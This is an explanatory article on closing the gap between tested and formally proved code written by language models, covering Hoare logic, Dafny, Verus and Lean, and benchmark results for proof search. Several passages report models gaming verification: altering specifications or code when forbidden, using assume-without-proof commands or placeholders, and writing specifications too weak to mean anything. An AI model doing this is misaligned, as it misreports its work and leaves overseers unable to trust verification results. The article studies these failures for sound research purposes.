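# Can automated proof search and autoformalization close the gap between code that passes tests and code that is proved correct?

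## What is the difference between passing tests and being proved correct?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, with a computer checking the proof. Few programmers do it. Most instead run the program on some inputs, compare the outputs with the answers they expect, and fix the program when the two differ. Developers mostly judge code written by large language models by testing it too. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) says formal verification is neglected because it takes far more human work than programming.

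Two lines of research aim to automate that work. Automated provers search for the proof. Autoformalization turns a request in ordinary language into a formal statement of what the program must do, because without such a statement there is nothing to prove. Judging how far either can get requires knowing what a proof adds to a passed test, which a very small program can show.

### A fault that tests miss

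Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the largest element of a non-empty list of integers, and gets the program below. Here `a` is the list, `n` is its length, and `a[0]` is its first element.

```
m := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m:  m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
return m
```

The program starts with m at 0 and raises m whenever it meets a larger element. It passes two tests, returning 3 on [3,1,2] and 5 on [5]. On [-2,-1] it returns 0, which is not in the list. It fails exactly when every element is negative, and random testing is a poor way to find such lists. If each element of a ten-element list has an even chance of being negative, only one list in 1,024 exposes the fault.

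Adding [-2,-1] to the tests catches this program, but not one that starts with m := -1000, which passes all three tests and then returns -1000 on the list [-2000]. A similar program exists for any finite set of tests. If m starts at a number c smaller than every element in every test list, the program passes every test but gives the wrong answer on the one-element list [c - 1]. (Computer integers often have a smallest value, and a program that starts m at that value is correct. But a faulty program can still pass by storing the test lists with their answers.) Bursuc and colleagues kept unit tests from the models they evaluated for much the same reason, since a model that sees the tests can easily write code to fit them.

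*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay, points out that testing every input proves a function correct if its inputs are finite in number. But there are soon too many inputs to test. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years on the machine he had in mind, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication. A list of just two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible values. Dijkstra concluded that testing a program as a black box can reveal bugs but cannot show that none are left. He proposed reasoning from the program's structure instead.

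### Writing down what the function must do

That reasoning needs a target. A *specification* is a statement in a formal language of what a program must do. It usually has a *precondition*, which says which inputs the program may receive, and a *postcondition*, which says what must hold of the output. For the largest element the precondition is that the list is not empty, $n \ge 1$. The postcondition has two halves:

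$$(\forall j,\; 0 \le j < n \Rightarrow a[j] \le m)\;\wedge\;(\exists j,\; 0 \le j < n \wedge a[j] = m)$$

In words: every element is at most m, and some element equals m. (The function only reads the list, so both halves are about the list as the caller supplied it.)

The postcondition covers all non-empty lists, including those nobody will ever try. On [-2,-1], the answer 0 satisfies the first half but breaks the second, so a program that meets the specification on every permitted input cannot contain the fault. The specification also excludes the variant with -1000 and a table of memorised answers. Both halves are necessary. The faulty program satisfies the first half on every list, so the first half alone would not exclude it. The specification does not prescribe a method, so a program that sorts a copy of the list and returns the last element would also meet it.

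### From a program to formulas

The standard way to connect code with a specification goes back to Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, a paper that the British computer scientist published in 1969. Its central notation is now known as the *Hoare triple*:

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. (Hoare originally wrote P{Q}R, with Q for the program.) The triple is the claim that if P is true before C runs, Q is true when C has finished. With the specification above, the claim is false for the faulty program but true for a repaired version that starts with m := a[0] and i := 1.

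As Hoare pointed out, a program that runs forever trivially satisfies every triple, because a triple only constrains what is true "when C has finished". He thought it was probably better to prove this conditional kind of correctness and rely on the machine to give a warning when it had to abandon a run. Many current tools also require a proof that the program terminates, typically using a quantity that shrinks on every pass of a loop and cannot shrink forever, such as n - i in the example.

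Proving a triple means applying a rule for each kind of statement in the program. The assignment rule says that a condition on x is true after x := f if the same condition, with f in place of x, was true before. For example, to prove that m equals a[0] after m := a[0], one must show that a[0] equals a[0]. For code without loops, a tool can start from the postcondition and apply such rules backwards, line by line, to get a condition on the inputs.

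Loops break this procedure, because the text does not reveal how many passes there will be. The remedy is a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before the loop and after each pass through it, from which the result of the loop can be proved. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, give the rule in its modern form:

$$\frac{\{I \wedge B\}\; C\; \{I\}}{\{I\}\; \text{while } B \text{ do } C\; \{I \wedge \neg B\}}$$

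The premise above the line, which one has to prove, is that if the invariant I and the loop condition B are both true, one pass of the loop body C leaves I true. The conclusion below the line is that if I is true at the start, then I is still true and B is false when the loop ends. The rule is ordinary mathematical induction applied to passes of a loop.

For the repaired program a suitable invariant is that i lies between 1 and n, that none of the first i elements exceeds m, and that one of them equals m. (Finding such a statement is often the hard part, for people and machines alike.) Once it is there, the triple comes down to three formulas:

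- **Start.** If $n \ge 1$, the invariant is true for m = a[0] and i = 1. It is, because only one element counts so far and m equals it.
- **Step.** If the invariant is true and i < n, it is still true after one more pass. Either a[i] exceeds m, and then the new m is a[i], which is larger than everything before it; or a[i] does not exceed m, and m can stay as it is.
- **End.** If the invariant is true and i < n is false, the postcondition is true. It is, because i must now equal n, and "the first i elements" means the whole list.

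These formulas are *verification conditions*. If they are all true, the program is correct with respect to its specification. They contain only arithmetic and logic, with no loops or instructions, and nobody has had to run the program on any list to obtain them. Hoare (2009) recalled in *Retrospective* that he had designed his 1969 rules to make such conditions easy to extract from a program containing assertions.

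The same exercise fails for the faulty version, which enters its loop with m = 0 and i = 0. Even if the invariant allows i to be 0, "one of the first 0 elements equals m" is false because there are no such elements. Without that clause, the invariant holds at the start, but the second half of the postcondition no longer follows at the end. No invariant will work, because the triple is false. This can be proved using [-2,-1] as the counterexample. A machine-checked proof that a claimed statement is false is called a *refutation*.

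### Two families of verifier

Few people would want to check formulas like these by hand for a large program. A *verifier* is a tool that accepts or rejects the claim that a program meets its specification. The verifiers that matter most here belong to two families, which differ in who produces the proof and what the user has to trust.

Dafny and Verus send the verification conditions to an *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver*, a program that automatically decides many logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. The solver typically looks for a counterexample. For the step condition above, that means values of m, i and the list that make the invariant true before a pass and false after it. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the condition is proved. It may also find a counterexample, stop without an answer or run out of time.

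Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in. Its reference manual compares using the verifier to using a type checker, since it runs as part of the compiler and the programmer responds to its errors by changing the code or the specification. The compiler leaves the specifications out of the finished program. Verus does a similar job for Rust, a language often used for fast low-level software. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026) explains that Verus sorts every expression into one of three modes (executable, specification or proof) and compiles only the executable part, so the proofs do not slow the finished program. At compile time, Verus translates the specifications into queries for a solver called Z3. According to its guide, Verus aims for code that satisfies its specification in every possible execution.

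The user of such a tool writes the code, the specification and any hints the solver needs, and never sees a proof. This is convenient when the solver succeeds, but Gloeckle and colleagues complain that its failures are opaque and offer little guidance on which invariant to change.

Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle belong to the other family, the interactive proof assistants. Someone has to construct an explicit proof, and a small part of the system, the *kernel*, checks every step. People rarely write out those steps. They write *tactics*, commands such as "do induction on the list" or "simplify", which generate them. In Lean and Rocq the result is a *proof term*, a formal object that encodes the whole proof. Lean's reference manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks such terms, so that a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. Rocq's manual calls this separation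 the de Bruijn criterion, under which the assistant may be large and complicated as long as the part users have to trust is small.

The kernel's check matters a good deal when a language model writes the proof, because models make mistakes fluently and a reader might take a bad proof for a good one. The kernel determines whether the steps follow, regardless of where they came from.

The families can be combined. Gloeckle and colleagues use a hybrid system inside Lean, in which the SMT solver CVC5 proves the verification conditions it can and a language model tries to prove the rest with explicit Lean proofs.

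### From the request to the checked proof

Put together, the whole path looks like this:

**request → specification → code → proof → check**

In the running example, the request is "return the largest element of a non-empty list", the specification is the two-part formula, and the code is the program. The proof is the invariant and the arguments for the three conditions. The check is the final step, done by Dafny or Lean's kernel.

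The first arrow is *autoformalization*, the automatic translation of a request in ordinary language into a specification. *Proof search* goes from code to proof. A language model, a solver or both automatically search for a proof of a fixed statement, guided by the verifier's responses. The last step, after a proof is found, is mechanical.

The order need not be strict. A step is *in the loop* if it runs while the code is being written, so that its failures lead to changes in the code, the specification or the proof. Bursuc and colleagues used a simple loop. The model received a specification and returned code and proof together. A script then looked for known cheats, such as Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and the verifier ran on the file. If anything failed, the model received the error messages and could try again, with five attempts in total on most tasks. It could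 also rewrite the code to make it easier to prove.

Gloeckle and colleagues built a more elaborate version, in which copies of a model work on separate verification conditions in parallel. If one copy marks its condition as unprovable, the system revises the program or its invariants and can keep any proofs the change does not affect. A prover run after the code is final can only report that it failed, but a system like Gloeckle's could revise the faulty program when it ran into the false start condition. The natural repair would be to change the first line, m := 0.

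Such a report does not show that the program is wrong. Dafny will reject the repaired function without its invariant, even though the function is correct. According to *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024), Verus can verify simple programs with no extra annotations but often needs them for functions with loops, collections and quantifiers ("every element", "some element"). This six-line function, with its specification, has all three. A rejection may mean that the program is wrong, that the right hint is missing, or that the solver ran out of time, and only a refutation shows that the program is wrong.

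Hoare wrote in his retrospective that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification itself. In the same article he withdrew his earlier view that proof and testing were opposed, having come to see them as two kinds of evidence that support each other. In the running example, for instance, a verifier given the faulty program, a suitable invariant and only the first half of the postcondition will correctly accept the proof. Someone who then runs the program on [-2,-1] and gets 0 will know at once that something is wrong.

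So the specification has to be *faithful*, meaning that it accepts the behaviour the requester wanted and rejects the rest. The *acceptance rate* is the share of outputs that a verifier accepts, whether or not the specification is faithful. The *unproven share* is the share of outputs that lack a machine-checked proof against a faithful specification. The faulty program with its half specification raises the acceptance rate but still counts as unproven. The repaired program also counts as unproven until somebody supplies its invariant, so the unproven share is not an estimate of how much code is wrong.

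## How large is the gap, and at which step is it lost?

Finding where the gap arises requires grading the code, the specification and the proof separately. Two benchmarks allow this, one with short exercises in Lean and one with competition problems in Rust.

The Lean benchmark, *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), has 189 tasks. Of these, 108 are translated from existing Dafny programs and 81 are adapted from the coursework of students learning program verification. The programs are short, with a median of nine lines. Each task comes with an English description, reference code, a reference specification and tests. The model has three separate jobs: writing the code, writing the specification, and proving that the code meets its specification.

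Running the tests grades the code, and Lean grades the proof. Specifications are harder to grade. Ye and colleagues use *positive tests*, which pair an input with a right output, and *negative tests*, which contain a forbidden input or a wrong output. A faithful specification has to accept every positive test and reject every negative one. For the largest element, the first half of the specification alone accepts the output 5 on the list [3,1,2], and a negative test with that pair would expose it. (Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if it admits only correct programs and complete if it admits all of them. The Rust benchmark uses the two words the other way round.)

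For *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) took harder problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, two competitive-programming websites, and prepared a specification, code and a proof for each in Rust with Verus. The median problem in their first release had 32 lines of code and 83 lines of proof. They left out problems that need features Verus does not support, such as floating-point numbers, and another 354 whose proofs they could not finish within their time limit, so the collection leans towards problems that people and tools could already prove. They also set an *end-to-end* task, in which the model gets only the English description and must produce a specification, code and a proof that each pass their own check.

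The table gives the best model's scores on each version of the two benchmarks. All scores are *pass@1*, the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt.

| Benchmark | Model | Code | Specification | Proof | End to end (VeriContest only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 2025 version (Ye and colleagues) | o4-mini | 61.4% | 51.0% | 3.6% | |
| VERINA, 2026 version (Ye and colleagues) | o3 | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% | |
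| VeriContest, first release, 946 problems (Xie and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 92.18% | 48.31% | 13.95% | 5.29% |
| VeriContest, revised, 1,006 problems (Xie and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 57.16% | 13.82% | 6.76% |

On the revised VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote code that passed its tests for 97.5% of the problems, but produced code with a proof against a faithful specification for only 6.8%.

Later systems have passed these scores. By October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) had reported, in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Lean proofs of all 1,325 theorems they had derived from VeriContest. The early scores are still useful for seeing how the steps combine.

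### Multiplying the steps

Suppose the three steps are independent, meaning that getting the specification right on some problem makes the model neither more nor less likely to get the code or the proof right on it. The end-to-end rate should then be the product of the three separate rates. For GPT-5.5 on the revised set this is

$$0.9751 \times 0.5716 \times 0.1382 \approx 0.077$$

or 7.7%, against a measured 6.76%. Xie and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for the measured rate at 5.3% to 8.3%, so the difference could easily be chance. (The first release gives much the same picture, with a product of 6.2% and a measured 5.29%.)

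Setting one factor in the same product to 1 gives a rough estimate of the rate if that step alone were perfect. Perfect proving would raise the rate to 55.7%, while perfect specifications would raise it only to 13.5% and perfect code only to 7.9%. The first release's figures give 44.5% for perfect proving and 12.9% for perfect specifications. On VERINA, o3's scores would multiply to 1.9%, or 38% with perfect proving.

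Most of the loss occurred at the proving step. A perfect prover would have multiplied the share of VeriContest outputs proved by about seven, but it would still have left 44% unproved, nearly all because of the specification.

The 55.7% barely depends on the assumption that the steps are independent. GPT-5.5 got the code wrong on 2.5% of the problems. If all of those errors fell on problems where it got the specification right, it would have both parts right on 54.7% of the problems. If none did, it would have both right on 57.2%. The 7.7% depends much more on independence, because problems that are easy at one step tend to be easy at the others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gets all three steps right on half the problems and all three wrong on the other half. Each step then has a success rate of 50% and the product is 12.5%, but the true end-to-end rate is 50%.

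The data show signs of this. GPT-5.5 proved 30.4% of the easiest group of Codeforces problems and 3.7% of the hardest, and its specification rate fell from 51.3% to 33.3% between the same groups. Of the ten models that Xie and colleagues tested, nine did better end to end than the product of their own rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 3.48%, where the product is 2.2%. GPT-5.5 is the exception, so its close match with the product is probably partly luck. Its shortfall comes from the 158 easiest Codeforces problems, where multiplying that group's own rates predicts about 24 successes and GPT-5.5 had 14. On all the other problems, the same method predicts 54 successes, and it had exactly 54. It isn't clear why GPT-5.5 did worse than expected on the easy problems.

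The multiplication has another weakness, which is that the separate tasks don't quite match the steps of the whole task. In the proof task, the model receives an expert's specification and code that the competition site has accepted, and it may not change either. In the end-to-end task, it can choose code that is easy to prove, or a specification that is easy to prove because it requires very little. The code rate also depends on what the model is given. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the reference specification along with the English description, its code score dropped from 97.51% to 84.49%. Models often copied types that exist only in Verus specifications into the executable code, or turned "for every element" literally into a slow loop. Using 84.49% as the first factor gives a product of 6.7%, which changes the estimate by a percentage point.

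### Why an output ends up unproved

An output can lack a proof because its code is wrong, in which case the code needs fixing. The code scores suggest that wrong code was a minor cause of missing proofs for the best model on VeriContest but a larger one for o3 on VERINA, where more than a quarter of the programs failed.

The specification can also be wrong, and this does not always look like a failure. It may be too weak, like the half specification for the largest element. Without its precondition, the full specification requires some element of an empty list to equal m. No program can do that, so the specification is *unsatisfiable* and a prover cannot find a proof even for good code. A contradictory precondition, such as "the list is empty and has at least one element", permits no inputs, so every program meets the specification.

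The remaining possibility is that the code and the specification are both correct but the prover has not found a proof. This explains every failure in VeriContest's proof task, because Xie and colleagues had a checked proof for each problem before they tested any model. The same cannot be assumed for VERINA, because Ye and colleagues wrote reference proofs for only 46 of its 189 tasks. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also cites a report by Harmonic, a company with an automated prover, of specification errors in 10% of VERINA. If such an error makes the statement false, no prover can prove it.

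The step scores, however, combine these causes with simple syntax errors. On VeriContest, 72.3% of GPT-5.5's failed specifications contained syntax errors, which affected about 31% of all problems. On about another 12%, the specification was well formed but had the wrong meaning. GPT-5.5 therefore scored 57% overall, but about 83% of the specifications that Verus could parse were correct. Some of those it couldn't parse would presumably have had the wrong meaning too. Claude Opus 4.7 more often wrote specifications that parsed but had the wrong meaning. It did so on about 37% of all problems, and only 42% of its parseable specifications were correct.

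The proof scores need even more careful interpretation. In 36.0% of its failed proof attempts, GPT-5.5 had changed the specification or the code, which the rules forbid. Syntax errors accounted for an even larger share. That leaves at most 28% of the failures, or about 24% of all problems, in which Verus could parse the file and the specification and code were unchanged, but the proof failed.

This suggests that the 13.8% reflects the difficulty of writing a first draft in an unfamiliar language more than the difficulty of the theorems. Results from repeated attempts partly support that reading. On a subset of 200 problems, allowing ten independent attempts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 10.0% to 21.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 6.5% to 21.5%. On VERINA, Ye and colleagues let o4-mini revise its proofs using Lean's error messages, which raised its score from 3.6% to 22.2% after 64 rounds.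 These are large relative gains, but more than three-quarters of the statements remained unproved. Xie and colleagues had more success when they built the benchmark. They produced all but 91 of the reference proofs in the first release using a coding agent based on GPT-5.3-Codex that could run Verus repeatedly and look up worked examples. A human stepped in if the agent had not finished within 20 minutes.

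### Why Dafny scores higher

Success rates also depend on the verifier. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models with the repair loop described earlier. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. People tend to quote these combined figures, but the best individual scores were lower, at 67.5% in Dafny for Claude Opus 4.1, and 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean, both for GPT-5.

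The three collections also contained different tasks. For example, about a quarter of the Lean tasks came from a set that relied on a recent Lean feature, and the nine models together solved only 7.6% of that set. Without it, the Lean figure would be about 33%.

Zhao and colleagues removed this problem by writing the same specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages. The algorithms are harder than most benchmark exercises and include red-black trees and shortest paths in graphs, where a proof has to keep track of a property of the whole structure and not just of one loop. They allowed Gemini-3 Flash 15 rounds of repair and GPT-5.3 Codex eight, and then had another language model judge whether each accepted program really was the requested algorithm. After that filter the scores were:

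| Model (Zhao and colleagues) | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny clearly leads for both models even when the specifications match. The order of the other two is less certain because GPT-5.3 Codex did equally well in both.

Lean scores lower partly because Dafny's solver does much of the proving that Lean leaves to the model. Lean proofs also require the right lemmas from a very large library, and Gemini-3 Flash kept citing lemmas that do not exist. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean's low score is mostly due to training, because models are trained on far more Lean mathematics than Lean programs. They also note that a person writing Lean sees the state of the proof all the time, while their models received it only five times per task.

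Verus also has a solver, so the amount of automation cannot explain why it scores lower than Dafny. Verus scores lower because its programs are real Rust. For example, a binary search may compute the midpoint of two positions as (lo + hi) / 2. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so the sum cannot overflow. In Verus the sum may exceed the largest machine integer, and the model has to prove that it does not or write the expression differently. The model also has to obey Rust's rules about which part of a program may use which memory, and keep specification types separate from executable ones. So part of Dafny's lead comes from proving easier theorems about programs that represent the machine less closely.

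The errors that Gemini-3 Flash made during repair fit this account. In Dafny, it fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and could use the remaining rounds to work on the logic. Its pass rate nearly tripled between the first answer and the last. In Verus, the syntax and type errors persisted through all 15 rounds, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to Verus's demanding syntax and the shortage of Verus code to train on. They also acknowledge that matching the specifications across languages produced some that a Lean user would not naturally write, which may have lowered Lean's score.

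### Accepted is not the same as proved

The 82% for Dafny measures how often the verifier accepted a solution. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successes across the three languages and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the verifier correctly accepted a proof of something other than what the original task required.

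Zhao and colleagues found a similar loss. Dafny accepted 43 of Gemini-3 Flash's 77 programs, but only 31 passed the second model's check. Some of the rejected programs used commands that tell the verifier to assume a claim without proof. Others implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as a version of union-find (a data structure that tracks which items belong together) without the step that makes it fast. Such a program gives the right answers and meets its specification. But speed was not part of the specification, so whether the program counts as proved depends on whether speed was part of the request.

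Experts make these mistakes too. Xie and colleagues had to correct 132 of their 1,006 specifications (13.1%). Negative tests exposed 60 of those, and human reviewers found the rest. One of the 60 was for the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, where the answer is [-1,-1] if the number is absent. The original specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted wrong answers like [-9,-8].

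Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both attempted that problem end to end. Opus wrote a correct binary search that passed every test, and Verus accepted its proof. But the postcondition Opus wrote required only that the result have two entries, so a program that always returned [7,7] would also have met it. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification, which required the list to be sorted and the returned positions to hold the right number, but Verus rejected its proof because it could not verify two assertions inside a loop. Both attempts count as unproved, although Opus's raises the acceptance rate.

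## How does a machine search for a proof about a program?

A language model can safely guess at proofs because Lean's kernel rejects wrong ones, so a failed guess wastes only computing time. A search can try thousands of wrong proofs as long as it finds one that is correct. Search methods differ in how much of the proof the model guesses at once and in how they use failed guesses.

### Whole proofs, sampled and repaired

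The simplest method is repeated sampling. The model writes a complete proof many times over, and the search keeps the first one that the verifier accepts. Researchers report the result as *pass@k*, the share of problems solved when any of k attempts may count. If a model has a chance p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a single attempt has a 1% chance of producing a proof, 128 independent attempts have a 72% chance of producing at least one. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, that falls to 1.3%. Sampling therefore works well when the model can already nearly write the proof, but it rarely works otherwise.

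Repeated attempts can easily fail to produce a long proof. If a proof has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently, it writes the whole proof correctly about once in 800 attempts. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 427 Lean tasks, with 128 attempts at each. The tasks came from VERINA, ALGOVERI and CLEVER, a set of 161 problems by Thakur and colleagues. GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest general-purpose model, proved 23.6% of the CLEVER tasks and less than 20% of each of the other two sets. Success rates levelled off early, so more attempts would probably not have helped much.

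Repair uses the attempts better because each new attempt starts from the failed proof and the verifier's error messages. Gloeckle and colleagues use this method in what they call a sequential agent, which keeps a history of its attempts and errors until a proof passes or the budget runs out. They also studied how to divide a fixed number of model calls between longer conversations and fresh starts, and found that starting again after 6 to 16 rounds worked best.

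That may not be true of the hardest problems. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, ran GPT-5.4 in a repair loop with a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library. With up to 50 model calls per task, it solved 95.0% of 423 Lean specifications from the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues. On the hardest of them, a single uninterrupted loop did better than the branching searches that Yao compared it with. (It isn't clear how much the library search contributed. Gloeckle and colleagues gave their agents a similar tool and found that it used up calls without raising the success rate.)

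Repair also depends on what the error message contains. A failed Dafny proof may produce little more than the failing line or a timeout. Tan's (2026) MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes several systems that turn such output into something a model can use. Laurel marks the place in a Dafny program where an assertion seems to be missing. ExVerus finds concrete values that break a Verus proof, so that the model can look for an invariant that excludes them.

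### One step at a time

Lean can check each tactic as soon as the model writes it, so a search can catch a wrong step before the proof is complete. In the 30-step example, a search that retries each step until it is right needs an average of 1.25 tries per step, or about 38 in total. Guessing the whole proof at once would take about 800 attempts of 30 steps each.

This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that a wrong step can be recognised immediately. Lean rejects a tactic that does not apply to the current goal, but a tactic can apply and still lead to a goal that cannot be proved, which may only become apparent many steps later. The search therefore has to keep several partial proofs and be able to return to an earlier one.

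The partial proofs form a tree with the original goal at its root. Some branches are alternatives, so if a model suggests both induction and simplification for a goal, only one has to work. Other branches must all succeed. For example, the step condition for the largest-element function splits into two cases, one where a[i] exceeds m and one where it does not, and a proof needs both.

Most of the methods for exploring such trees come from mathematics. GPT-f, an early system from OpenAI, always extended the partial proof that its model scored as most likely to succeed. HyperTree Proof Search tracked which branches were alternatives and which all had to succeed, and learned during the search which goals were promising. According to Tan, it raised the share of theorems proved in Metamath, an older proof system, from 65.4% to 82.6%.

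These gains carry over only partly to programs. BFS-Prover-V2, which searches a tree of tactics, was the best of the four specialised provers that Li and colleagues tested, but it proved only 23.8% of their 427 tasks.

Yao let a language model, rather than a fixed rule, direct the search. In one design, the branches were partial proofs, and a parent agent chose which of them its subagents should continue. In the other, each branch was a subagent's whole conversation, including what it had tried and why it had failed. The second design solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks than the plain repair loop and used fewer tokens, but tree search has not replaced the plain loop.

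### Splitting a goal into lemmas

A single tactic is a very small unit for planning a proof. People usually plan in lemmas, which are intermediate claims that they prove separately and then combine. Li and colleagues built Goedel-Code-Prover around this idea. One of their examples is a function that finds the one number that appears only once in a list where every other number appears twice. Its proof has six lemmas and more than 130 lines.

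The program uses its own helper function to pick out all copies of a number. Lean's library contains nothing about this function, so the first lemma proves that the length of its output equals the library's count of that number. The library's theorems about counting can then be used. Other lemmas prove that an element with count one exists, that the program finds one, and that there cannot be two. The model has to invent all these lemmas because the specification doesn't suggest them.

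A bad lemma can be false, useless or as hard as the original goal. Goedel-Code-Prover checks a proposed set of lemmas in two ways before trying to prove any of them. The model must supply a Lean proof that the lemmas together imply the goal. A tool called *quickcheck* then tries each lemma on random inputs and rejects the set if it finds a counterexample. If the set passes both checks, the system measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal. It writes d(G) for the number of logical and program operators in a goal G, and combines the sizes of the lemmas $L_1, \dots, L_k$ into

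$$\bar d = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{d(L_i)/T}$$

where T is a constant that controls the smoothing. The result is slightly more than the size of the largest lemma. The score is then

$$S = \max\left(1 - \frac{\bar d}{d(G)},\; 0\right)$$

or 0 if the set failed either check.

In the example, the goal has 18 operators, and Li and colleagues consider splitting it into two lemmas with 7 and 8 operators. If T is 1, the combined size is about 8.3 and the score is 0.54. A lemma that merely restates the goal has size 18 and scores 0, so the model gains nothing by proposing one.

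Li and colleagues acknowledge that counting operators is a crude way to measure difficulty, since a short statement can be very hard to prove. But the measure worked well in practice. When a VERINA problem that the system proved was compared with one that it did not, the proved problem had the better score about 90% of the time.

The search repeatedly splits the largest open goal, for up to 128 rounds or until another split would leave more than 32 lemmas open. It then tries to prove each lemma using the repair loop, again for up to 128 rounds. With 32 independent runs per problem, the system proved 68.8% of VERINA, 54.0% of CLEVER and 62.3% of ALGOVERI, and 62.0% of the 427 tasks overall. Its model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

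The comparison with BFS-Prover's 23.8% is unfair because the systems had different computing budgets, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Goedel-Code-Prover could make about 135,000 model calls on one problem if every run used its whole allowance, while most of the other systems made 128. With a single run, Goedel-Code-Prover proved 29.1% of VERINA.

Li and colleagues got better evidence that splitting helps by changing one part of the system at a time. Gemini-3-Flash proved 19.6% of VERINA when it had to write whole proofs. When GPT-5.2-Pro split the goals and Gemini-3-Flash proved the lemmas, they proved 54.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that Li and colleagues did not train, went from 20.1% to 44.9% when they put it into the same search. Some of these gains presumably come from the extra calls, but sampling alone levelled off well below these figures.

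### From a failed goal to a stronger invariant

The methods described so far assume that the goal can be proved. For a program with a loop, whether it can be proved depends on the invariant, which the model also has to find. If the invariant is wrong, some verification condition may be unprovable.

The largest-element function shows how a search can recover from this. Take the corrected program, which starts with m := a[0] and i := 1. Suppose the model's first invariant says that i lies between 1 and n and that every element seen so far is at most m. An SMT solver can prove that this is true at the start and that each pass preserves it. It can also prove the first half of the postcondition, that every element of the list is at most m. One goal is left over, which in Lean would look roughly like this:

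```
h_range : 1 ≤ i ∧ i ≤ n
h_upper : ∀ j, j < i → a[j] ≤ m
h_done  : n ≤ i
⊢ ∃ j, j < n ∧ a[j] = m
```

The lines that begin with h are facts the prover may use. The last line is what it has to prove, that some element equals m.

No proof exists, because when the list is [3], n = 1, i = 1 and m = 7, all three facts are true and the conclusion is false. Yet the program is correct, and m is never 7 when it runs on [3]. A verification condition contains only what the invariant states about the loop, and this invariant allows m to be too large. So a counterexample to a verification condition may only mean that the invariant is too weak, not that the program is wrong.

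The leftover goal also suggests the repair. None of the facts ties m to an element of the list. The missing fact is the goal itself, restricted to the part of the list that the loop has already seen:

$$\exists j,\; 0 \le j < i \wedge a[j] = m$$

Adding this clause gives the invariant used in the earlier hand proof, so the clause is true at the start and each pass preserves it. When the loop ends, i equals n, so the clause becomes the remaining goal, which completes the proof. The solver's earlier proofs remain valid because their conditions have the same conclusions and one more assumption.

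An invariant can also be too strong. Suppose the model had added that *exactly one* of the elements seen so far equals m. This is true at the start but fails on the list [3,3], where the second element also equals m. No extra fact would help, so the model has to weaken the clause to "at least one". Gloeckle and colleagues say more generally that an invariant needs strengthening if the available facts are insufficient, and weakening if the conclusion itself is unprovable. If neither works, the program may be wrong.

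### WybeCoder

Gloeckle and colleagues automated this process in WybeCoder, whose name honours Edsger Wybe Dijkstra. It uses Velvet, a language inside Lean with ordinary loops and Dafny-like annotations. The search goes as follows:

1. A language model writes a program and its invariants for a given specification.
2. Velvet generates the verification conditions, the solver CVC5 proves those it can, and the system turns every leftover goal into a separate Lean theorem.
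3. Several agents work on these theorems in parallel, each with its own repair loop. An agent can return a proof, or it can report that its goal looks unprovable and request a change.
4. If every goal has a proof, the system assembles them into one proof of the whole program.
5. If any agent has requested a change, the model rewrites the program or its invariants accordingly and the search returns to step 2. If goals remain but no agent has requested a change, the attempt fails.

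The model may rewrite the program only after an agent has met a goal that it considers unprovable. The system names each goal after the invariant it came from so that it can reuse finished proofs. In the largest-element example, the proofs about the upper bound would keep their names when the model added the new clause.

In one published example, the task is to add up the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers and prove that the result agrees with a formula. GPT-5 wrote a simple loop and an invariant giving the sum so far. CVC5 proved everything except the postcondition. The leftover goal required showing that two polynomial expressions are equal, which the model proved in Lean with an 82-line lemma.

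Gloeckle and colleagues compared this system with their plain sequential agent, which used the same language and solver. The table gives the share of VERINA tasks each solved.

| Model (Gloeckle and colleagues) | Sequential agent, 32 rounds × 16 attempts | Separate goals, 8 rounds × 128 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
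| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

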